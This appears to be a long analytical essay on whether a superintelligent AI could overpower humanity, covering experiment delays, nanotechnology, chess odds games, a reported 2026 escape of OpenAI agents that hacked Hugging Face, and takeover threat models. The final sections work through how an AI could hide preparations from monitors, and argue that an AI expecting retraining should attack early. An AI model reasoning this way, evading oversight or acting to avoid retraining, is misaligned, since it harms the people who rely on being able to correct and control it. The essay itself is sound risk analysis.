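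The navigator only needs to predict the currents until the next correction takes effect, not for the whole voyage. An AI could similarly cope with people it can't predict months ahead if it learned quickly what they had done. In a chaotic system, where errors grow exponentially, the feedback has to arrive within the prediction horizon. An AI that can predict a government's behaviour for five days can work around its decisions if it learns of them the next day, but not if it learns of them a month later.

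Delay also makes it easy to correct too much. Someone in an unfamiliar shower turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, turns it further, and then gets scalded. Suppose that each second they correct a fraction *k* of the temperature error, using a reading that is *d* seconds old. The temperature settles only if

*k* < 2 sin(*π* / (4*d* + 2))

With a delay of one second, someone adjusting the water temperature can correct almost the whole error each time. With a delay of ten seconds, correcting more than about 15% makes the water swing between hot and cold by larger and larger amounts. A smarter controller would allow for the adjustments that haven't taken effect yet. Intelligence is an advantage here, but only if the controller can predict what those adjustments will do.

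Sandberg applies the same reasoning to organisations. If an organisation takes longer to notice, understand and react to a challenge than the challenge takes to develop, it will probably fail to deal with it. His example is an empire whose army reaches a rebellious province after the rebels have raised their own army. Emperors addressed this problem by giving local governors the power to act. An AI could give its distant copies the same power, but they might get in each other's way.

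Feedback delays add up when a plan needs many attempts. If an AI has to make, test and redesign a chip 20 times, and each round takes 14 weeks, the work takes more than five years even if the design takes no time. By comparison, 20 rounds of a ten-second software test take less than four minutes.

### How long new inventions take

*Contra EY* argues that an AI could not invent the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario without years of physical trial and error, and would need people to do this work. Its evidence is how long people have taken to develop new technologies. Mass-produced aircraft came 27 years after the Wright brothers started work. Submarines took 63 years to get from a working prototype to sinking a warship, and mRNA vaccines took 36 years to get from the laboratory to mass production. People have sometimes worked much faster, as when Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in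 143 days during the Second World War, but by then engineers had decades of experience with aircraft. The essay concludes that an AI would need people to manage its supply chains for at least 30 years.

That figure is the weakest part of the argument. As one commenter objected, these intervals include long periods when hardly anyone was working on the problem. For example, the essay counts 40 years from Einstein's work on relativity to the atomic bomb, but physicists did not discover fission until December 1938. The bomb followed in less than seven years, once governments had a reason to fund it.

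The essay's more general claim, that new technology takes physical trial and error, is much stronger, and even some of the essay's critics accept it. One agreed that an AI would need a lot of trial and error, but wasn't sure it would be as slow as a human. He or she thought secrecy might be a serious constraint, but that with human cooperation the AI would work much faster than people do. Another critic seriously doubted that humanity would survive more than a year after the release of an AI that could plan and reason as well as most accountants. There is little evidence for either the 30-year figure or the one-year figure.

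Anonymousaisafety's comment argues more concretely that an AI would face delays because factories aren't general-purpose machines. No factory an AI could take over today would make an entirely new product without human help. Workers supply raw materials, carry parts between production lines and assemble the results, and they have to alter the equipment by hand to switch to a new product. The commenter could easily imagine a superintelligence speeding up chip production, but asked whether it could cut the time to ten weeks or to one. It would have to design and install faster machines before it saw any benefit. Most of these delays would remain if the AI bought the factory instead of hacking it.

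One reply is that an AI might need only a few special devices. *Contra EY* describes the millions of people whose work goes into an ordinary pencil, from mining graphite to shipping rubber. A commenter answered that making a handful of pencils is much easier than building the whole industry. This is a good reply if the AI is making a weapon that can copy itself. It is less convincing if the AI also has to keep its own computers running after the people who supply them are gone, since it would then need most of the industry behind them.

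### Learning more from fewer tests

Yudkowsky and Soares expect better thinking to reduce the need for experiments, and an old puzzle shows how large the savings can be. One of 1,000 bottles contains a contaminated chemical, and a test that takes a day can detect even a trace of it. Testing one bottle a day takes about 500 days on average, but testing a mixture of drops from half the remaining bottles each day takes ten days, because each result rules out half of them.

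A tester can find the contaminated bottle in one day. The tester numbers the bottles in binary, prepares one mixture for each of the ten binary digits, and adds a drop from each bottle to the mixtures for the digits that are 1 in its number. The tester then tests all ten mixtures at once. The mixtures that test positive show which digits are 1 in the contaminated bottle's number.

Better thinking has made the search about 500 times faster, though each test takes as long as before. Unless it already had some reason to suspect particular bottles, even a superintelligence would need at least ten tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 bottles. It would also have to wait a day for the results. The method works only because samples from different bottles can be mixed and tested together. Engineers can't mix a thousand engine designs together, and they often don't know what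 to build next until they see how the last version failed.

*Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* lists several ways an AI might save time on tests. It might realise that existing data contains the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It might run many unreliable tests in parallel. If a quick test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 independent runs is right about 98% of the time. It might also run several experiments together and separate the results afterwards, or build a device that does the experiments faster than people could.

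An AI might also skip the test and build something that works whichever hypothesis is true. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the first GPS satellites, which they say carried one clock that allowed for Einstein's theory of relativity and one that didn't. Covering two possibilities takes little extra work. But if a machine has ten uncertain features with two possibilities each, there are 1,024 combinations to prepare for, although a flexible design might handle many of them together.

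They also compare software with space probes. Programmers release software that doesn't quite work and fix it later, whereas engineers plan a probe carefully because they can't repair it after launch. The comparison shows that people plan more when experiments are expensive. But engineers also spend years testing a probe on the ground, so even there careful thought hasn't replaced physical tests.

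Einstein is Yudkowsky and Soares's best example of learning a lot from very little data. His general theory of relativity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, and they argue that careful thinkers could have accepted it without waiting for the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight. They say this test came eight years after the theory. Einstein did predict the bending in 1911, but his value was half the correct one, and he doubled it in 1915 when he completed the theory. He found the mistake by thinking, which supports their argument, but anyone who had built a device in 1911 that depended on his prediction would have built it wrong.

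Their other historical example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and did most of the mapping in its last two years, using better methods and equipment. This does show people finding and removing a bottleneck, but the project still took 13 years, and most of that time passed before the better methods were ready.

### Why simulation doesn't replace the laboratory

An AI could avoid many physical experiments if it could calculate what a new material or machine would do. The relevant equations have been known for about a century, but solving them exactly is impossible in practice for all but very small systems. The smallest repeating unit of table salt has 28 electrons, and an exact description has to cover every combination of their positions. Even if each electron had only ten possible positions in each of three directions, the description would need 10<sup>84</sup>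 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists use approximations instead. One quantity they often want to predict is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which helps to determine the colour of an LED and how a transistor works. A quick method called LDA takes time proportional to the cube of the number of electrons, and often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. A more accurate method called GW takes time proportional to the fourth power. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons, and each unit of work takes equally long in both methods, the times grow like this:

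| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

With the GW method, a computer a thousand times faster could handle fewer than six times as many electrons in the same time. Even the best version of the method has missed the band gap of diamond, one of the simplest materials, by about 8%. The computational physicist who called parts of the mail-order scenario "probably incomputable" works on problems of this kind, and guessed a more than 99% chance that at least one step would need extensive experiments.

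This is a good objection to the idea that an AI could calculate everything, but designers don't need to. They can choose designs that are easy to predict, and a commenter on *Contra EY* expected an AI to do this by avoiding proteins whose behaviour was uncertain. Programs can also learn to predict results without solving the equations, as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did when it learned to predict protein shapes from known examples. *Contra EY* pointed out in 2022 that AlphaFold 2 couldn't show how proteins combine with other molecules such as drugs, but two years later AlphaFold 3 could predict many of those combinations.

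Rough simulations already help laboratories decide what to test. If a quick calculation rules out 90% of 1,000 candidate materials, and a slower one rules out 90% of the rest, the laboratory has to make only ten, although the calculations could have wrongly ruled out the right material. An AI with better approximations might need to make only one or two, but it would still have to make and test them.

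### Machines built from atoms

Yudkowsky's scenario relies on molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things by placing individual atoms or molecules. Yudkowsky and Soares cite biology as evidence that this is possible. Algae are tiny solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day, and every cell contains ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions. Evolution can improve a design only through small steps that are each useful, so an engineer should be able to find designs that evolution could not reach. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler calculated what machines made from stronger materials such as diamond could do. Yudkowsky and Soares treat his figures as a lower limit.

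Biology shows that such machines can exist, but not how long it would take to invent new ones. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that the problem is "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that the testing wouldn't take very long.

The chemist Richard Smalley doubted that machines could place atoms freely. *grey goo is unlikely*, a post arguing against self-replicating nanobots, quotes his objection that controlling a reaction so precisely would take "something very much like an enzyme". Enzymes usually work in water, which would rule out many of the materials Drexler had in mind. One response is that Smalley was attacking a position Drexler never held.

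Attempts to build these machines met a more practical problem. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. One of its first goals was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A simulation suggested that its best tool would fail four times out of five, but a later one suggested it would succeed every time. Nobody found out which was right, because the project's only experimental team, Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond's surface atoms are extremely hard to see, and without an image of the surface, the researchers couldn't tell whether they had placed anything on it.

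This was a small and poorly funded project, so its failure is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. But it shows how a practical problem can stop a design that looks good in calculations. An AI might invent a better microscope or choose another material, as Moriarty's group did when it switched to silicon. Those steps would take laboratory time and perhaps human workers. If humans have a one in a thousand chance of discovering the plan each day, it has about a 69% chance of staying secret through a year of such work.

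Yudkowsky and Soares say the argument of their book doesn't depend on nanotechnology, and its main scenario doesn't include machines that build atom by atom. The engineering objections therefore hardly affect the weak claim. They count more against the idea that an AI could act at once, because self-copying machines were supposed to let it do without human factories and couriers. Without those machines, it would face the same delays as everyone else, at least at first.

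### Estimates for one technology at a time

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how difficult particular inventions would be. The essay quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. It says that rapid improvement in AI is quite plausible, but that we don't know whether a shortage of brilliant workers is what holds such inventions back.

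Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology and defining it exactly, then stating how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they can control. Researchers could then estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, and test how the estimate changes with different assumptions. The only public example Epoch AI could think of is Damon Binder's study of solar power. Binder designed a simple system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that its capacity could double within weeks. If each doubling took three weeks, capacity would grow a thousandfold in about seven months. That is very fast for an energy industry but slow compared with human politics, and the estimate applies only if the robots already exist.

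A superintelligence may be impossible to model, so Epoch AI suggests modelling a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter AIs could too. But smarter AIs might also succeed where the billion failed, so these estimates are more useful for showing that something is feasible than for ruling it out.

This kind of forecasting has worked before. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits it chose successful examples, and the Nanofactory Collaboration's plan for 2030 is a less successful one. Still, critics can check an estimate for a particular technology, unlike a general claim that AI would be fast or slow.

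### Where machines already act faster than people

In software, an AI can often decide, act and see the result in a fraction of a second. Computers in financial markets do all of this without waiting for people. By 2010 they were trading shares in less than ten milliseconds, far too fast for a human to step in. Sandberg describes how oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military posted a message about the Yom Kippur War, fought 40 years earlier. Traders trying to react first did not have time to check what the message meant.

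An AI trying to act at once would face the same trade-off. Once it thinks fast enough, its decisions have to wait for information, and acting before it arrives raises the risk of a mistake. Faults in software that depends on people can also take a long time to appear. A program may run a billion operations a second and still contain an error that shows up only when a customer does something unusual next month.

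People can act at machine speed too, if they decide beforehand what the machines should do. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them, and stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices move too sharply. Defenders could set a data centre to disconnect itself when it detects certain kinds of activity. But an automatic safeguard responds only to the signs its designers chose, so it may miss an attack that looks different, or shut down a valuable system on a false alarm.

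Prepared responses matter most when there is little time to think. A missile from Moscow takes about half an hour to reach Washington, which leaves just enough time for a phone call between leaders. A missile fired between Islamabad and Delhi takes about five minutes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which carries a Reuters investigation, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days* give these dates:

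| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 | First attempt to leave the test environment |
| 11–13 | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system has attacked it |
| 18–19 | OpenAI staff find evidence of the escape in their own logs |
| About 20 | The two companies discuss the attack for the first time |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts that its technology was responsible |

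OpenAI told Reuters that its report contained "several inaccuracies", but didn't identify them.

The break-in lasted about two days. The dates alone don't show how long human hackers would have needed for the same work. But the attack was far from instantaneous, even though it was by software on software, where machines should have their greatest speed advantage.

OpenAI responded more slowly than its agents acted. It took about nine days from the start of the break-in to discuss the attack with Hugging Face, by which time the threat had been contained. The evidence had been in OpenAI's logs, but Hindustan Times reports that the company often runs many tests at once and that its staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble in the weeks before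 the attack. Better monitoring might have caught the agents without anyone having to think faster.

The fourth premise therefore held against OpenAI in this case, since its agents had finished before the company responded. People were slow to look, so the agents didn't need to act at once. How much such a head start helps an AI depends on the task. Nine days is too short to make a batch of chips, but it could be plenty of time to copy software onto other computers.

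## Whether better play beats greater resources

An AI that had copied itself onto other computers would still start with far fewer resources than the people trying to stop it, who have armies, power stations and nearly all the world's factories. Chess is one way to test how far better planning can make up for such a gap, because the stronger player can give odds, which means starting with pieces missing.

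### An amateur against Stockfish

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), tried this against Stockfish 14. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players predicts their results. A player whose opponent is *D* points stronger should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. International Masters have ratings of about 2400 and grandmasters usually have 2500 or more. titotal's rating was about 1100 and Stockfish's about 3549, so in normal chess titotal should score about one point in 1.3 million games.

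titotal then removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played it at full strength on the website Lichess, where it had one second to calculate each move.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | Result | titotal's estimated win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | A few | Lost them all | None given |
| Rook | About 50 | First draw after about 20 games, first win after about 30 more | 2% |
| Two bishops | 4 | Two wins, two losses | 50% |
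| Queen | 10 | One loss | 90% |

The percentages are wins divided by games, so they are very rough. Two wins in four games would be unsurprising for any true win rate between about 7% and 93%. titotal also seems to have stopped at the first win with the rook, which tends to make the rate look too high. But the difference between the rook and the queen is far too large to be chance.

titotal's method was to avoid big mistakes and trade pieces whenever possible. By the usual count (a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9), a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30. After both sides lose their knights and bishops, the count is 27 to 18, so the advantage has grown from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less because it starts in a corner and does little until late in the game. By the time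 titotal could use it, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

An advantage is also worth more to people who know how to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. If the same is true of armies and data centres, the size of humanity's advantage matters less than how well people would use it.

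titotal was responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting an AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. By the same reasoning, titotal argues, it would seem obvious that Stockfish could win without its queen, and it couldn't. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reached a similar conclusion by calculation. It put AlphaZero's rating at 3500 and the value of a pawn at 200 points. Losing a queen would then bring AlphaZero down to about 1500, and a grandmaster would crush it.

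### Leela without a knight, a rook or a queen

Both arguments relied on engines that nobody had trained to play with pieces missing. Volunteers have since trained Leela Chess Zero, a free program based on AlphaZero's design, to play this way.

Their first version used an ordinary Leela network with a setting called contempt, which makes the program assume its opponent is weaker. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the grandmaster David Navara won six games, lost two and drew two against this version in March 2024, when it played without a knight. In December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, won one game, lost six and drew seven against a version with a network trained for the handicap.

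According to Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the volunteers train these networks by taking a strong existing network and generating 100,000 to 500,000 games in which Leela starts a piece down against a program that imitates human players. Another team member adds that the two sides never swap colours, so the network learns handicap play for one colour and human play for the other.

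The results below against Joel Benjamin, against Fabiano Caruana and in one-minute games come from Kaufman's discussion with Blass (2025) in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* covers the Nakamura match, and *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) covers an unofficial match with Aleksandr Lenderman. The rook results are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and the result against Jeffery Xiong is from its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

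| Leela plays without | Human's time for the game, plus extra per move | Opponent | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Caruana, then second in the world | 9 | 94% |
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Nakamura | 16 | 88% |
| Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | Lenderman | 18 | 83% |
| Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | Benjamin | 8 | 44% |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 59 | 75% |
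| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 31 | 71% |
| Queen (opponent lacks a knight) | 3 minutes + 1 second | Xiong | 34 | 41% |
| Queen | 1 minute | Players above 3000 on Lichess's scale for very fast games | 446 | 81% |

Nakamura did unusually well to win even one game against the version without a knight. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games, without a win. Xiong was the only player to win a $300 prize for beating the version that gives up its queen for a knight, although International Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the two speeds allowed. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day.

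titotal's success against a missing queen would probably not survive a change of opponent. In 2024, the queenless version of Leela was already performing at a rating of 2000 to 2700 on Lichess, depending on the time limit, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). titotal's Lichess rating for slower games was 1600. Even at the bottom of Leela's range, the Elo formula gives titotal an expected score of about 9%, compared with a win rate of about 90% against Stockfish.

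The forum essay's calculation is also wrong. It implies that a queen is worth about 2,000 rating points, but the Leela team estimates that each point of material the program gives up lowers its rating by about 70 points, or roughly 630 for a queen. Leela proved these estimates wrong after training for the situation it was in, without needing to get much better at normal chess. An AI planning a takeover would presumably try to get training for its own situation.

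### Why training for the handicap helps

An ordinary chess network has trained on few games that start with pieces missing. When the Leela team tested ordinary networks in such games, the networks played worse with each piece removed, and without bishops they made pawn moves as if the bishops were still there.

Ordinary search causes a second problem because it assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. Suppose Leela is losing and has two possible moves. After the first, every reply wins for the human. After the second, only one reply wins, and human players find it 60% of the time. An ordinary search that looks far enough ahead scores both moves as losses, so it has no reason to prefer the second. A program that knows how people play would instead choose the move *m* with the highest value of

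Σ<sub>*r*</sub> *P*(*r* | *m*) · *V*(*m*, *r*)

where *P*(*r* | *m*) is the chance that the human answers *m* with reply *r*, and *V*(*m*, *r*) is Leela's chance of winning afterwards. It would choose the second move, which succeeds 40% of the time.

This makes the handicap versions closer to a best response to human play than ordinary engines are. According to a post on Lichess, it also makes them exploitable, like a player in matching pennies who bets on heads.

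*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changed the search so that it continues to account for the human's weaknesses. The program chooses its own moves in the usual way, but after a set number of visits to one of the opponent's positions, it freezes the share of visits that each reply has received. It then samples replies in those proportions, even if a deeper search shows that some of them are blunders. Joshi tested both kinds of search by having the program play without a queen against a fixed opponent.

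| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, more calculation made the ordinary program play worse. As it searched deeper, it assumed better replies from its opponent, and eventually it rejected traps that the real opponent would have fallen into. The new search added about 150 rating points against people online.

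Good handicap play also reverses titotal's strategy. Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, so Leela avoids even trades. Sadler, another grandmaster, writes that finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that Leela often has to give up a few extra pawns to do so.

Better play can overcome greater resources only against opponents who make mistakes. Leela without a rook starts in a lost position, so a perfect opponent would beat it whatever it did. A policy that defeats it therefore exists, but even very good players rarely manage to follow one, which is enough for the weak claim.

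### What time to think is worth

In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that very fast games prove nothing, because people make careless errors when they have only seconds to move. Kaufman agreed that Leela's performance would fall by several hundred rating points in long games, but said it was hard to recruit strong players for such games.

The rook results indicate roughly how much time matters. Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in fast games and 2321 in long ones, a gap of almost 600 points. Weaker opposition in Jerusalem may explain part of the gap, since Leela performed at 2417 against the titled players there. The remaining gap of about 500 points is still larger than the roughly 200-point difference between an extra knight and an extra rook. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in long games a player needs a rating of about 2600 to break even with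 the knight and 2400 with the rook.

People trying to stop an AI might therefore gain more from a slower conflict than from a somewhat larger advantage in resources. But winning was still hard with more time. Lichess scores each player's accuracy by how much their moves hurt their chances. Nobody in Jerusalem won with a score below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%. Leela was playing up to 12 games at once on one graphics processor, at the speed of a fast game.

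Players who were willing to settle for a draw had an easier time. Participants in the queen-for-knight challenge found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela usually repeated moves when far behind. In the discussion of Nakamura's matches, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082 posted three fast games he had played with an extra rook, all of them draws. He locked the pawns together and then mostly moved his king back and forth between two squares, in one case until move 125. Under the rules of chess, such a game eventually ends in a draw. In a real conflict, no rule would end the standoff, and an AI could use the standoff to grow stronger.

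Online results may also overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong post, suggests that people who start winning move on to a harder handicap, while those who keep losing stay at the same one. People may also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. The Jerusalem organisers reduced these problems by paying players for wins and draws.

Practice helped people too. One commenter on the post, with a fast-game rating of about 2470, needed about 70 games against the queenless version to bring their score above half. People would not get 70 attempts at stopping a takeover, but an AI also could not rehearse one the way Leela practised chess.

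### How far the comparison goes

titotal acknowledges that chess leaves out much that favours the more intelligent side, including secrets, new technology, betrayal and a far wider choice of strategies. It also leaves out much that favours humans. An AI discovered early might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for its electricity and computers.

One reader replied that discovering a hostile superintelligence early is also a contest of intelligence, because the superintelligence would hide its hostility, as in Yudkowsky's 2021 account. In chess, by contrast, both players know from the first move that they are playing, and they can see every piece.

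The balance of resources can also change more than it does in chess, where a player can gain material only by moving a pawn to the far end of the board. If an AI starts with a thousandth of the defenders' resources and doubles its own every month while theirs stay the same, it will catch up in ten months. If the defenders discover it in the third month, they have more than a hundred times its resources, but by the ninth they have only about twice as much. An estimate of humanity's advantage therefore means little unless it specifies the date it applies to.

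Another objection is that skill may count for more in richer domains. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay pointed out that a person can hold a perfect program to a draw in tic-tac-toe, but the best chess and Go programs are far ahead of people, and the real world offers more strategies than any of these games. A commenter on the LessWrong post had noticed a similar effect within chess. The commenter, a beginner who had played perhaps 15 normal games, beat Leela in about 40 minutes when it lacked both knights and both bishops. With so few pieces, Leela had few possible moves, and the beginner could check each one for danger. Defenders might try to simplify a conflict in the same way, for example by cutting an AI off from networks instead of trying to outwit it on them.

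People fighting an AI could also act outside the rules. After the Benjamin match, Kaufman reported that Leela had played about 500 games without a knight and lost only one, which it forfeited when a Windows update restarted his computer. The conditions of Leela's latest challenge exclude wins caused by a crash or a lost connection. In a real conflict such wins would count, and switching off the computer would be among the first things people tried. An AI could likewise cut off their power or communications.

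Acting together would help people more in a real conflict than it does in chess. The forum essay says its author would bet their life savings that AlphaZero could win 100 even games before all the world's grandmasters, working as a team, won one. But a chess team of any size still makes one move at a time, while in a real conflict thousands of people could search data centres at once.

### People with AI systems of their own

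The Leela challenge banned help from other chess engines. A player who started with an extra rook and copied Stockfish's moves should easily beat Leela, because Stockfish would make few of the mistakes that Leela relies on.

Barak and Edelman argue that people in a real conflict would have this kind of help. They distinguish AI systems that pursue short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, from systems that plan over years. In their view, the relevant contest is between a long-term AI and humans assisted by short-term AI. They compare it to a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company run entirely by AI.

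The long-term AI could use short-term systems too, so both sides would have excellent engineers. They would then differ mainly in long-range strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help least because the future is hard to predict. They argue that humans would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were the only powerful AIs in several important fields. Otherwise, people could get the same abilities from safer systems.

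They give several reasons to doubt this would happen. Developers can train AI on tasks that people can grade soon after it finishes them. They may also be able to extract useful parts from a long-term system, much as Stockfish's developers borrowed ideas from AlphaZero. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so people could use a plan they couldn't have thought of themselves. For defence, short-term AI could help prove that important software has no exploitable flaws, and could monitor other AI systems.

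Chess suggests that the defenders' systems need not be as strong as the AI they face. They might be weaker, particularly if that AI is the newest model and the defenders have to rely on older ones. titotal thinks a less intelligent AI that people can control might defeat a much more intelligent one if it had enough resources. Some defensive work also requires little intelligence, such as reading logs promptly, which might have exposed the Hugging Face attack sooner.

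It would be worse if the hostile AI had broken into the helpers, or if they were copies of it with the same goals. Suppose five monitoring systems each have a 50% chance of noticing an attack. If they are independent, all five miss it only about 3% of the time. If there is also a 20% chance that the attacker controls them all, they miss it about 22% of the time. Adding more monitors of the same kind can't bring that below 20%. Using systems from different companies would help, provided they didn't share a weakness.

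Helpers might also be unwilling. Companies train their models to refuse requests for help with hacking, so a model might refuse a defender who asked it to break into a hostile AI's servers. A model with goals of its own might decide that it would gain more if the other side won.

Barak and Edelman would answer that the helpers should have only short-term goals. A system that cares only about whether one piece of code is secure has no reason to take sides in a longer struggle. They accept that training for short-term goals could accidentally produce long-term ones, but think preventing this would be easier than giving an AI the right long-term goals.

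Even an honest helper is useful only if people can tell good advice from bad. A chess player can check an engine's suggestion against another engine in seconds, but *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* argues that distinguishing good safety research from AI output trained to look good takes a great deal of human work. The post also predicts that developers will respond to disappointing results by training more capable systems and giving them more tools. Stronger helpers would be less likely to be outmatched, but they would do more damage if they turned out to be working against the defenders.

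## Whether a takeover would need optimal play

Leela can win without one of its rooks because its opponents make mistakes. According to the weak claim, an AI could defeat humanity in much the same way, and it would have some advantages that no chess program has. It could choose when the conflict began and prepare before anyone knew about it. The defenders would have to stop every plan it tried, because a single success would be enough. It would have to outplay only the people it faced, who might be divided, busy or asleep.

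An AI could have all these advantages without computing a best response to anything. How much they help depends mostly on whether it can stay hidden and on what happens after a failure.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky's argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* doesn't require AIs to plan better than people do. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one has enough computing power to run a great many copies. If training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations, for example, and each copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the same amount of computing could run about 320 million copies for a year. Using figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that a company could run several hundred million copies of a system that can do any job a person can do from a computer. That is more than a hundred times the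 size of the American armed forces, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

Karnofsky assumes these AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it. Most of them would behave well at first, because people would keep making more of them as long as they were useful. He compares this to a civil war, in which rebels mostly avoid isolated and hopeless attacks until they see a chance to win together.

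The AIs would also need what he calls an "AI headquarters", because people could otherwise attack or unplug the few places where most of the servers are. Human allies could rent the property so that it looked like an ordinary business, or the AIs could use a company's own servers and fake evidence of normal work. Once the headquarters had weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

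The argument depends more on whether the AIs would cooperate than on how many there are. Some people expect rival AIs to keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if the AIs' goals differ from ours and they are willing to work together. That is true, but it repeats his assumption that they would cooperate. Copies of one model probably share its goals, but a rival company's model might have different ones and could gain by reporting a takeover plot.

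Such a large conspiracy would also be hard to keep secret. If each of 300 million copies has a one in 100 million chance per year of revealing the plan to someone who believes it, the chance that at least one will do so in a given year is about 95%. Karnofsky expects some AIs to cause trouble early, but he doubts that this would make the world stop using AI. Consistent with his view, people kept using AI after the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI's researchers spent more of their time on safety.

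### Preparing without being noticed

In Yudkowsky's 2021 account, the AI waits in secret until it is almost certain to win, but he thought people might get a warning first. An AI would probably realise that a takeover would benefit it before it realised that it should hide the idea, so its operators might see it plotting for a while. He expected them to find reasons to carry on anyway, and to conclude that their training had worked when they could no longer see the plotting.

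According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the time people discovered that an AI had only pretended to share their goals, it might have made many copies of itself and broken into the systems meant to shut it down.

Preparing for a takeover takes resources that somebody usually keeps track of, such as electricity, warehouse space and hired chemists. The more of these the AI gathers, the more likely people are to notice. Suppose each month of preparation adds ten percentage points to the chance that its attack would succeed, starting from zero. If humans have a 5% chance of discovering and stopping it each month, the AI does best to prepare for ten months, which gives it about a 60% chance overall. If they have a 20% chance each month, it does best to attack after four or five months, and its chance falls to about 16%. Monitoring that misses the AI in most months can therefore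 still protect people by pushing it to attack before it is ready.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. How well an AI has to hide also depends on how closely people are watching, and OpenAI took days to notice that its agents had escaped.

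### When to act

A simple rule describes the AI's choice. Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI and failure is worth 0. Let *w* be the value of waiting, including anything the AI might gain by attacking later or by never attacking at all. If its chance of succeeding now is *p*, it should act when

*p* > *w*

An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon might have a *w* of 0.3, and would attempt a takeover with a 35% chance of success. An AI whose position is secure, with a *w* of 0.95, would not attempt one even with a 90% chance.

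*Can the AI afford to wait?* gives two reasons why *w* might be low. Further training might change the AI's goals, or the developers might switch to a different model. Replacing one strange goal with another would matter little to people but would be a catastrophe for the AI. Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of success today and expects a 90% chance in a year, but thinks there is a 60% chance that its developers will retrain it first. If it waits, its chance of success is 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, so it should act now, even though it would probably fail.

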